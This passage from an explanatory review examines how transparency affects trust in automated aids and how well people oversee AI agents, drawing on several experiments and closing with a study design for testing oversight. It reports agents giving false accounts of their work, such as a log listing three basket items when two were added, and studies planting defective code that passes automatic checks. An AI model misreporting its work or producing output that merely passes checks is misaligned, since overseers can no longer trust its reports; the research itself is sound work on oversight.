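| Wrong advice rejected | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Time taken for a correct decision | 17.2 → 14.3 seconds | 18.0 → 13.5 seconds |

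Reliability had a large effect on trust. Transparency made people faster and more accurate, and they found the Recommender easier to use, but they did not trust it significantly more. The experiment would probably have detected a gain in trust of about 0.3 points, but it could have missed a smaller one.

Transparency may still affect trust. The experiment had no low-transparency group, and even the medium display revealed a good deal of the Recommender's reasoning. Participants also learned after each mission whether the advice and information had been right, so they could judge the Recommender by its record, and the extra detail had less effect on their opinion of it.

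Transparency didn't make trust ratings track reliability better either. People trusted the reliable version more than the unreliable one with both displays, and the gap didn't differ significantly between them. Gegoff and colleagues still conclude that transparency improved calibration, based on how people used the advice. With the medium-transparency display, people used correct advice less accurately when the Recommender was less reliable, but this drop disappeared with the high-transparency display. People's use of advice can therefore improve without a change in the trust they report.

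It is less clear whether transparency also helped people catch errors. In a later summary, Tatasciore and colleagues wrote that it helped people reject wrong advice from the less reliable Recommender, but the original paper reports no overall effect of transparency on correct rejections and no interaction with reliability. With the high-transparency display, people rejected 76% of the wrong advice from the less reliable Recommender and 65% from the more reliable one.

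### When transparency does raise trust

Other experiments have found that transparency raises trust, often when the displays they compared differed more in what they showed. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), participants used both a low- and a high-transparency display for the vehicle task, and trusted the aid more with the high-transparency one. Tatasciore and colleagues also found a small gain in trust in their 2024 experiment, which compared low with high transparency. People who see both displays can compare them, which may make a difference in ratings easier to detect than in the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, where each participant saw only one.

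In *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* (Eloy, Doherty and colleagues, 2022), 38 students worked in pairs with an agent to study past crimes in Denver and decide where to place resources to prevent new ones. Both the agent's transparency and its reliability affected how much the students trusted it. When the agent communicated less, the students also trusted each other less, so an agent's display may affect a team in ways that a questionnaire about the agent would miss.

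Gegoff and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that, like theirs, varied both reliability and transparency. In one, participants worked with a simulated swarm of drones that was 70% or 90% reliable, and both reliability and transparency raised trust. In the other, participants monitored a simulated team of soldiers with an autonomous helper, and only reliability affected trust. Transparency did not make trust respond significantly more to reliability in any of the three experiments. Trust ratings therefore provide little support for the idea that transparency calibrates trust, although some experiments show that it increases trust.

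The drone-swarm experiment, by Hussein and colleagues, also suggests that people with the same level of trust may behave differently depending on where that trust comes from. Eloy and colleagues report that trust built on reliability was associated with greater reliance on the swarm and fewer rejections of its recommendations, while trust built on transparency was associated with more correct rejections. If that is right, an overseer who trusts an agent because they can see how it works is more useful than one who trusts it because it has rarely failed.

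Eloy and colleagues describe this as an effect of the two kinds of trust, but the finding is a correlation from an experiment with 32 people. Participants who paid closer attention to the display may have both trusted the swarm more and noticed more of its mistakes. In that case, raising their trust would not have helped them notice more mistakes.

People also link trust to understanding when they describe their own experience. In *An analysis of the role of different levels of exchange*, a study of people working with a robot, participants made more positive comments about trust when a display showed them more of what the robot was doing. One said they needed visual information to be sure that the system understood them and to feel safe. This explains why people like such displays, but it doesn't show that the robot is safe.

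The same caution applies to regaining trust after a failure. In *It's a disaster!* (2020), an AI agent failed to help people during an unusually hard trial, then apologised and explained. Trust fell after the failure, and transparency was most beneficial for restoring it. Restored trust is warranted if the agent correctly explains that the problem was rare, but an overseer should stay suspicious if the agent is likely to fail again.

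### Prompts to check and the size of other influences

A more direct way to correct misplaced trust is to tell people about it. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice*, some participants received a message when their trust was inappropriate, telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. This feedback did not make their use of the advice more accurate or add to the benefits of transparency, possibly because it didn't specify what to look for. A more specific warning, such as one that an agent often mishandles refunds, might work better, but this would need testing.

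*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) combined studies of influences on trust. In studies that compared groups or conditions, features of the automation changed trust by an average of 0.53 standard deviations, and characteristics of the people by 0.49. In studies that reported correlations, the average correlation with trust was 0.41 for features of the automation and 0.16 for characteristics of the people. The studies had too few results on the environment to estimate its influence.

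These averages suggest that designers can influence trust, but they combine different features of automation, so neither 0.53 nor 0.41 is the effect of transparency. They also measure only how much trust changes, so a feature that raised trust equally in good and bad systems could show a strong effect without improving calibration.

### When two questionnaires agree too well

Researchers often estimate the link between transparency and trust by giving the same people a questionnaire about each. This method produced the correlations of 0.30 to 0.56 between trust and scores on SIPA or the predictability scale. It tends to overstate the link because each person answers both questionnaires, usually within minutes and on similar scales, a problem known as shared-method bias.

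Suppose a developer is in a good mood, likes the billing agent's tone and tends to agree with statements. All three will raise both their transparency rating and their trust rating. If such influences account for 30% of the variation in each score, the scores will correlate at 0.30 even if everything else about them is unrelated. More generally, in this simple case:

observed correlation = 0.30 + 0.70 × correlation of the remaining parts

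An observed correlation of 0.56 would then mean that the remaining parts correlate at only (0.56 − 0.30) / 0.70 = 0.37. The 30% is illustrative, and the true share is usually unknown. Random errors in people's answers pull correlations down, which can partly offset this inflation.

Overlapping questions add to the problem. "Predictable" is one of the MDMT's trust items, and predictability is also part of perceived transparency, so the two scales correlate partly because they measure the same thing.

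The correlation can mislead designers, because a display can improve a rating that correlates with trust without increasing trust. In Schuff and colleagues' study of restaurant reviews, perceived predictability and trust were positively correlated, yet highlighted words scored higher than bar charts on predictability and lower on trust. Gegoff and colleagues found a strong correlation between trust and usability, but the more transparent display improved only the usability ratings.

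The same bias affects claims that trust predicts reliance. McGrath and colleagues asked 270 people to read a description of an AI system, rate their trust in it and say whether they would follow its recommendations. Trust was the only significant predictor in a model that explained over 70% of the variation in those intentions. But nobody had to follow a recommendation, so the result largely shows that one self-report predicts another.

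To avoid the bias, researchers can randomly assign displays, test what people understand, and record whether they rely on the agent. If researchers still want a trust rating, they can collect it at a different time from the transparency rating, so that a passing mood is less likely to affect both.

### Does trust explain what people do?

Even if transparency changes reliance, trust may not be the reason. A clearer display might instead help people spot the right answer themselves. Researchers use mediation analysis to estimate how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, such as trust.

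Suppose a new display increases the share of an agent's work that people accept by six percentage points. It also raises trust by 0.5 points. Among people using the same display, each extra point of trust goes with eight more percentage points of acceptance. The analysis divides the total effect as follows:

- **Through trust:** 0.5 × 8 = 4 percentage points
- **By other routes:** 6 − 4 = 2 percentage points

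Miller recommends this kind of analysis for measuring how much a system's trustworthiness affects reliance through perceived trust. In another drone-swarm experiment, Hussein and colleagues varied the swarm's reliability and concluded that trust mediated its effect on reliance. Greater reliability also led people to reject fewer of the swarm's wrong recommendations. So even when trust explains why people rely on a system, that reliance may be inappropriate.

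The eight-percentage-point figure is the weak part of the analysis, because the researchers decided at random who saw which display but not who trusted the agent. People who trust it more may also be busier or less skilled, which could make them accept more of its work. If people rate their trust at the end, those who accepted the agent's work may also trust it more because they saw it succeed. Measuring trust before the decisions removes this last problem but not the others. A stronger test would vary trust separately, for example by showing some people a good part of the agent's record and others a bad part, while everyone uses the same display.

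Mediation analysis can still help rule out an explanation. In Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, the more transparent display raised the accurate use of correct advice from 0.88 to 0.94 but had no detectable effect on trust. If a display doesn't change trust, it can't improve reliance through trust, however closely the two are related. The better explanation is that people could see more clearly whether the information behind the advice was correct.

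## How well people oversee today's AI agents

In most of the experiments on transparency and trust, people judged one recommendation at a time. In several studies published in 2026, people instead checked the work of agents that browse the web, write code or edit spreadsheets. They missed many of the agents' errors, often while feeling sure the work was right.

### How agents differ from decision aids

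The Recommender in the vehicle experiments gave one piece of advice, and students had 25 seconds to judge it. A web-browsing agent may take dozens of steps before it produces a result, and a mistake in any of them can spoil that result. Its task is also less clear-cut, because a request for a good hotel in Madrid has many acceptable answers, while one of the two vehicles was always better.

A user's idea of a correct result can also change while the agent works. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) saw people add dishes to an order after reading the menu. One person asked for every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, noticed that one of six was missing, and decided that five were probably enough. Grading these results against the original request would mark some as failures even though the users were satisfied.

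Users also look away while agents work. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, recorded what 16 people did while agents made videos or built small web applications. With the ordinary interface, the median wait was 76 seconds. People left the agent's tab in 26 of 56 waits and spent 35% of the waiting time away from it, for example answering a manager's questions or browsing lunch menus. They knew researchers were recording them, so they may look away more when nobody is.

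People who watch an agent don't always understand what it is doing, either. Pu and colleagues had earlier interviewed 12 people who used agents every day. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch errors, but they mostly found its trace illegible.

### Twelve people and a web-browsing agent

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that can browse the web and run code. Users can edit its plan before a run and take over the browser at any time, and they must approve actions that can't be undone. The trace of each run lists the planned steps, describes each action, summarises groups of actions and includes screenshots.

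In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once, which encouraged them to divide their attention.

| Task | Completed attempts | Attempts that ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in the basket | 9 | 1 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Compare annual passes with day tickets for a family visiting an aquarium | 12 | 10 |

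The aquarium comparison failed most often because the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, which happened in six attempts. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, whose residents have separate prices. Only two people noticed this, one because the agent had asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

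In the failed pizza order, the agent had added three items according to the log. The participant believed this, but the basket contained only two. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway, so people don't always act on a problem they notice.

These figures show that users can miss a decisive assumption even when a detailed record contains it. Nine of the 12 participants found the material repetitive, too long or hard to make sense of. The figures don't show how many errors a better trace would have prevented, because they measure people and agent together and the study had no second interface for comparison.

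### Why a reasonable process misleads

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter summaries and asked 12 people, eight of them from the first study, to judge finished answers. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A "citation" summary justified the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants could also view the full trace at any time.

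| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification did best, but each summary was tested on a different set of three tasks, so the flowchart's tasks may have had harder errors. The difference between 39% and 65% is also only six judgements out of 23. In some tasks, the researchers accepted "insufficient information" as a correct judgement. The comparison is a good reason to test specifications further, but it doesn't show that they work better.

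People's explanations of their mistakes are more informative. Several accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed logical, or because they would have done the same. This mistake is easy to make with the Madrid trip, because a careful assistant would also find hotels near the client, check them against company rules and hold the closest. The agent's error was in how it carried out one of these steps, and a flowchart of them could look the same whether or not the agent managed to open the list of approved hotels.

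A reasonable-looking process is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right when most wrong answers also come from one. Suppose half of all answers are right, and 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong answers come from a reasonable-looking process. Seeing such a process then raises the probability that an answer is right from 50% to only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%.

People still need to see the process. One participant caught an error because the flow of decisions lacked a necessary step, checking whether the writer of a review had a child. Others felt lost with the specification, which gave them only requirements and assumptions. Participants went back to the original trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation summary. An overview can reveal a missing step, but people need the details to find a step that went wrong.

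Participants particularly liked the list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors. One participant ranked the specification first because it was the only summary that showed what the agent could not find. This supports including assumptions and unsuccessful searches in an agent's reports.

### Faster checks and more confidence in missed errors

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshots. The researchers wrote these entries by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a green tick.

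Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the standard trace and four with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. This makes it possible to compare effects on different scales, such as seconds and confidence ratings:

g = (average with new interface − average with old interface) / pooled standard deviation × small-sample correction

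When people correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 229.6 seconds with the new interface and 270.8 seconds with the standard trace. The pooled standard deviation, which combines the spread in the two conditions, is about 61.7 seconds, so the difference is −41.2 / 61.7 = −0.67 standard deviations. Small samples tend to exaggerate such differences, and multiplying by a correction factor of 0.97 gives g = −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

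| Measure | Standard trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The small gain in accuracy came from people accepting more right answers. The published averages imply that they accepted all 24 right answers with the new interface, up from 22, and caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. Tatasciore and colleagues found a similar pattern in their vehicle experiment: a more transparent display helped people accept good advice but not reject bad advice.

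The change in confidence is more worrying. With the standard trace, people were less confident when they accepted a wrong answer (3.64) than when they accepted a right one (5.05). With the new interface, the two ratings were almost the same (4.82 and 4.71), so low confidence no longer helped to flag wrong answers. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have contributed, because they are prominent even when they are false. People also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and miss an error elsewhere.

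These results come from very few people. The interval for the difference in time includes zero, so the interface may not speed up error finding at all, and the interval for confidence only just excludes zero. Both calculations also treat judgements as independent, although the same 12 people made them. Many participants used the browser to do the task themselves, which could have hidden a real difference between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in everyday life, so they might catch fewer errors there.

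### Programmers and defects that pass every check

The billing function that ignores refunds comes from an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. In it, 36 programmers each worked with a coding agent on six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one defective program that passed the automatic checks, and one defective program that failed them. A comment beside the failed check explained the problem. The programmers knew from the start that passing the checks didn't prove the code correct.

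The programmers resolved 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. They resolved the missing refunds most often, 75% of the time, but resolved only 8% of the defects in a task called Conflicts. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, and is a poor guide to how many defects programmers would catch in other work.

The researchers traced how far each attempt got.

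| Stage | Attempts that reached it, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked the work beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

(Programmers fixed another two defects without following this route, which makes 28.)

Most of the failures happened because the programmer never looked in the right place. In 23 attempts, the programmer made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code without saying what to look for. Even a test that suits the task can miss the defect. For example, a programmer who tested the billing function with a cancelled charge would see the correct balance and learn nothing about refunds. In five attempts, the programmer produced output that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it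 meant.

Better checks seem to have helped more than additional ones. In each round, programmers went beyond the required tests in about 91% of attempts, but the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Between rounds, they had seen how their first three programs performed, so they may have learned what to test or begun to expect planted errors. One said the results made them think there might be a trap, which people rarely suspect in ordinary work.

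A visible failure may also make people more careful, but not for long. Programmers resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct program came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so this needs a larger test. If the result holds up, the extra care prompted by an occasional failure could fade quickly during a long run of good work.

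Success also rose with programming skill. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents had no detectable relationship with success. A company may therefore get better oversight by choosing people for their skill in the work itself rather than their experience with agents.

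### Feeling careful, checking and catching the defect

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish between three kinds of oversight, which researchers have to measure separately.

| Kind | Meaning | How they measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived oversight | How carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the agent's work | Ratings of confidence and thoroughness, from 1 to 5 |
| Behavioural oversight | What people visibly do to find or evaluate evidence | Tests, code inspection, rereading the brief and questions to the agent |
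| Effective oversight | Whether people's evaluation identified and dealt with the defect | Whether they resolved the seeded defect |

Programmers rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 failed attempts with a confidence rating (79%). In both rounds, confidence was almost as high for failures as for successes. Programmers also did some additional checking in most failed attempts, so a supervisor who saw only confident programmers running tests would have had little reason to worry.

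Programmers' ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, but only for comparing the same person's work across tasks. The sixteen programmers who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded. Programmers who generally rated themselves higher didn't spend significantly more time or run significantly more tests than others, so a manager shouldn't use these ratings to decide which of two people checks more carefully.

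Time on the task separated success from failure more clearly. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent defects that they caught and 5.8 minutes on those that they missed. Part of this gap is the time they spent repairing the defects they found. They also spent a larger share of the time without typing when they resolved the defect (62% against 43%), possibly because they were reading or thinking, so keystroke counts could underestimate the effort of careful reviewers.

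The researchers also recorded eye movements with smart glasses and heart and breathing measures with a watch. Across all attempts, people fixed their gaze on fewer points per minute when they resolved a defect. But the 16 people who resolved one defect and missed the other fixed their gaze on more points per minute while working on the one they resolved. The watch measures didn't distinguish success from failure. Employers can't yet use either set of measures to judge whether someone is overseeing an agent properly.

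Effective oversight is the most important kind, but researchers can measure it only when they know where the defects are. Its definition also doesn't cover mistaken rejections of correct work, so researchers have to count those separately.

### Reviewing afterwards or taking part during the run

In the last two studies of the web-browsing agent, people reviewed finished work, but an overseer can also influence the work earlier. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and identified four forms of oversight. Developers set limits in advance, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. They also plan the work with the agent, monitor the run, and review the result.

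The developers discussed review most. They probably watched so few runs partly because they gave agents small tasks, which finished quickly and were easier to check. But they found the agent's code harder to understand than their own, and they had to review all of it again after each correction because the agent might have changed something else. Some trusted the agent when they lacked the knowledge to judge its work. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it looked legitimate.

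One developer said that redirecting an agent during a run didn't get it back on track, so they had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. Twelve of the 17 developers interviewed worked for the same company. Coding agents have also changed a great deal since the interviews, so current ones may respond better to correction.

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for users taking part in an agent's work. Its agent, PISTA, pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps. The user sees the formula, the cells it uses and an explanation, and can ask questions or correct just that step. If later steps depend on the correction, PISTA redoes them and keeps the earlier version for comparison.

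Sixteen people completed one spreadsheet task with PISTA and another with a version that made all its changes at once and summarised them.

| Average result | PISTA | Version without pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of task requirements met | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Issues found per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Relevant points in people's explanations of the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |

People gave fuller explanations of what PISTA had done, and the difference was statistically significant. They also felt more in control. But they met almost the same share of the requirements, and Sabouri and colleagues report no significance test for the small difference in issues found. Some of those issues came from the tool's own suggestions. The explanation score counted the steps, formulas and other details people mentioned, so it may partly reflect how much PISTA had just told them.

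Sabouri and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight requires participation rather than better tools for review. Their experiment didn't test this conclusion, because it compared participation with a basic summary, not with a good review interface. Participants said PISTA helped them catch things they would otherwise have missed, but one also said that trusting PISTA more had made them feel less need to check thoroughly.

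Taking part in planning may not help people judge the agent either. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied users of language-model agents and, according to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, found that involving them in planning did not support appropriate trust. Sabouri and colleagues add that plausible but flawed plans easily misled users. Users who helped write a plan may be even more inclined to accept work that appears to follow it. However, the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues considered planning essential for avoiding misunderstandings.

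Pu and colleagues tried a lighter form of participation with Sidecar, a side chat that listed decisions the agent had made without instructions and suggested ideas to explore while the agent worked. People left the agent's tab during only seven of 63 waits, and some discovered gaps in their requests. They also reported a higher mental workload, partly because they had to work out how the suggestions related to the task. Someone absorbed in planning the next feature may not be checking the current one, and the study doesn't show whether people caught more of the agent's errors.

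None of these studies gave people the same errors to catch during a run and afterwards, so we don't know which works better. The best time to check probably depends on the decision. It makes sense for the travel agent to ask about a non-refundable fare before it pays, because the answer depends on the traveller's preferences and payment is hard to undo. But if it asked for approval at every step, the traveller would soon feel the fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe. The missing refunds are easier to test for once the whole function exists.

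### How to test whether people can oversee an agent

A company could combine the best features of these studies to test its own agent. For example, it might want to know whether people catch more of the billing agent's errors with a new interface that lists requirements and assumptions than with the current trace.

The team should recruit people who will oversee the agent, with a realistic range of skill. Each person judges 16 pieces of work, eight with each interface, over two sessions. The team shows recorded runs so that everyone sees the same work. Participants should have other things to do while a run plays and be free to use their usual tools. Before the test, people who know the work should agree on which results are acceptable and when "not enough information" is a reasonable answer. If a participant would accept a different result because they interpret the request differently,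 the team should record this separately, not as a missed error.

Four of the eight pieces of work with each interface should contain a seeded error. The best source of errors is the agent's past failures, which might include an ignored requirement, an unstated assumption, an estimate in place of a missing price, and a false report of success. Each error should pass the automatic checks, but participants must be able to find it from the evidence they have. A pilot would show which errors almost everyone or almost nobody catches. The team shouldn't tell participants how many errors to expect, or give them their results before the end.

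The interface has to repeat the agent's false claims, including any undeserved green ticks. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote their lists of requirements by hand. If software will eventually write these lists, the test should use that software, because it could make mistakes too.

Each piece of work should appear in the old interface for half the participants and in the new one for the other half, so that easier tasks aren't mistaken for a better interface. Half the participants should start with the old interface and half with the new one. A separate group who see only the finished work would show whether either trace helps at all. To test the effect of participation, another group could work with an agent that makes the same errors but pauses during the run to ask questions. The team would have to include the time people spend answering them.

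| Kind of oversight | What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived | Confidence in each judgement, averaged separately for errors caught and missed | Whether the interface reassures people who are wrong |
| Behavioural | Tests run, evidence opened and time before the judgement | Whether people looked where the error was |
| Effective | Correct rejection rate, hit rate, and the share of errors that people diagnosed and repaired | Whether people caught the error, and at what cost in good work rejected |

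The company should choose its main measure in advance, and the correct rejection rate is the natural choice. It can then estimate how many judgements of seeded errors it needs for each interface:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of errors that people catch with the old and new interfaces. The factor 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. To detect an improvement from 40% to 55%, the company needs about 170 judgements with each interface. At four per person, that means 43 people. This figure is rough because the formula treats all judgements as independent. If the new interface helps some people much more than others, the company will need a larger sample.

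By the same formula, a study of 12 people can reliably detect only large differences. The third study of the web-browsing agent had 24 judgements of wrong answers for each interface, and people caught 54% of the errors with the standard trace. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement, the study would have needed the new interface to raise this to about 88%. It therefore can't rule out a useful gain or a harmful loss.

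A study of a dozen people is enough to reveal that an interface hides an important assumption, and a company should run one before it pays for a larger study. But a small sample can't show that two interfaces are equally good, or reliably compare beginners with experts. A study of any size that lasts only an hour or two can't show how people will check the agent after months of good results.

Small samples are also poor evidence that people will stop a rare but serious error. Suppose 12 people each see the agent prepare to delete the members' records, and all 12 stop it. The true rate at which people fail to stop it could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. The company would also need to block such deletions by technical means.
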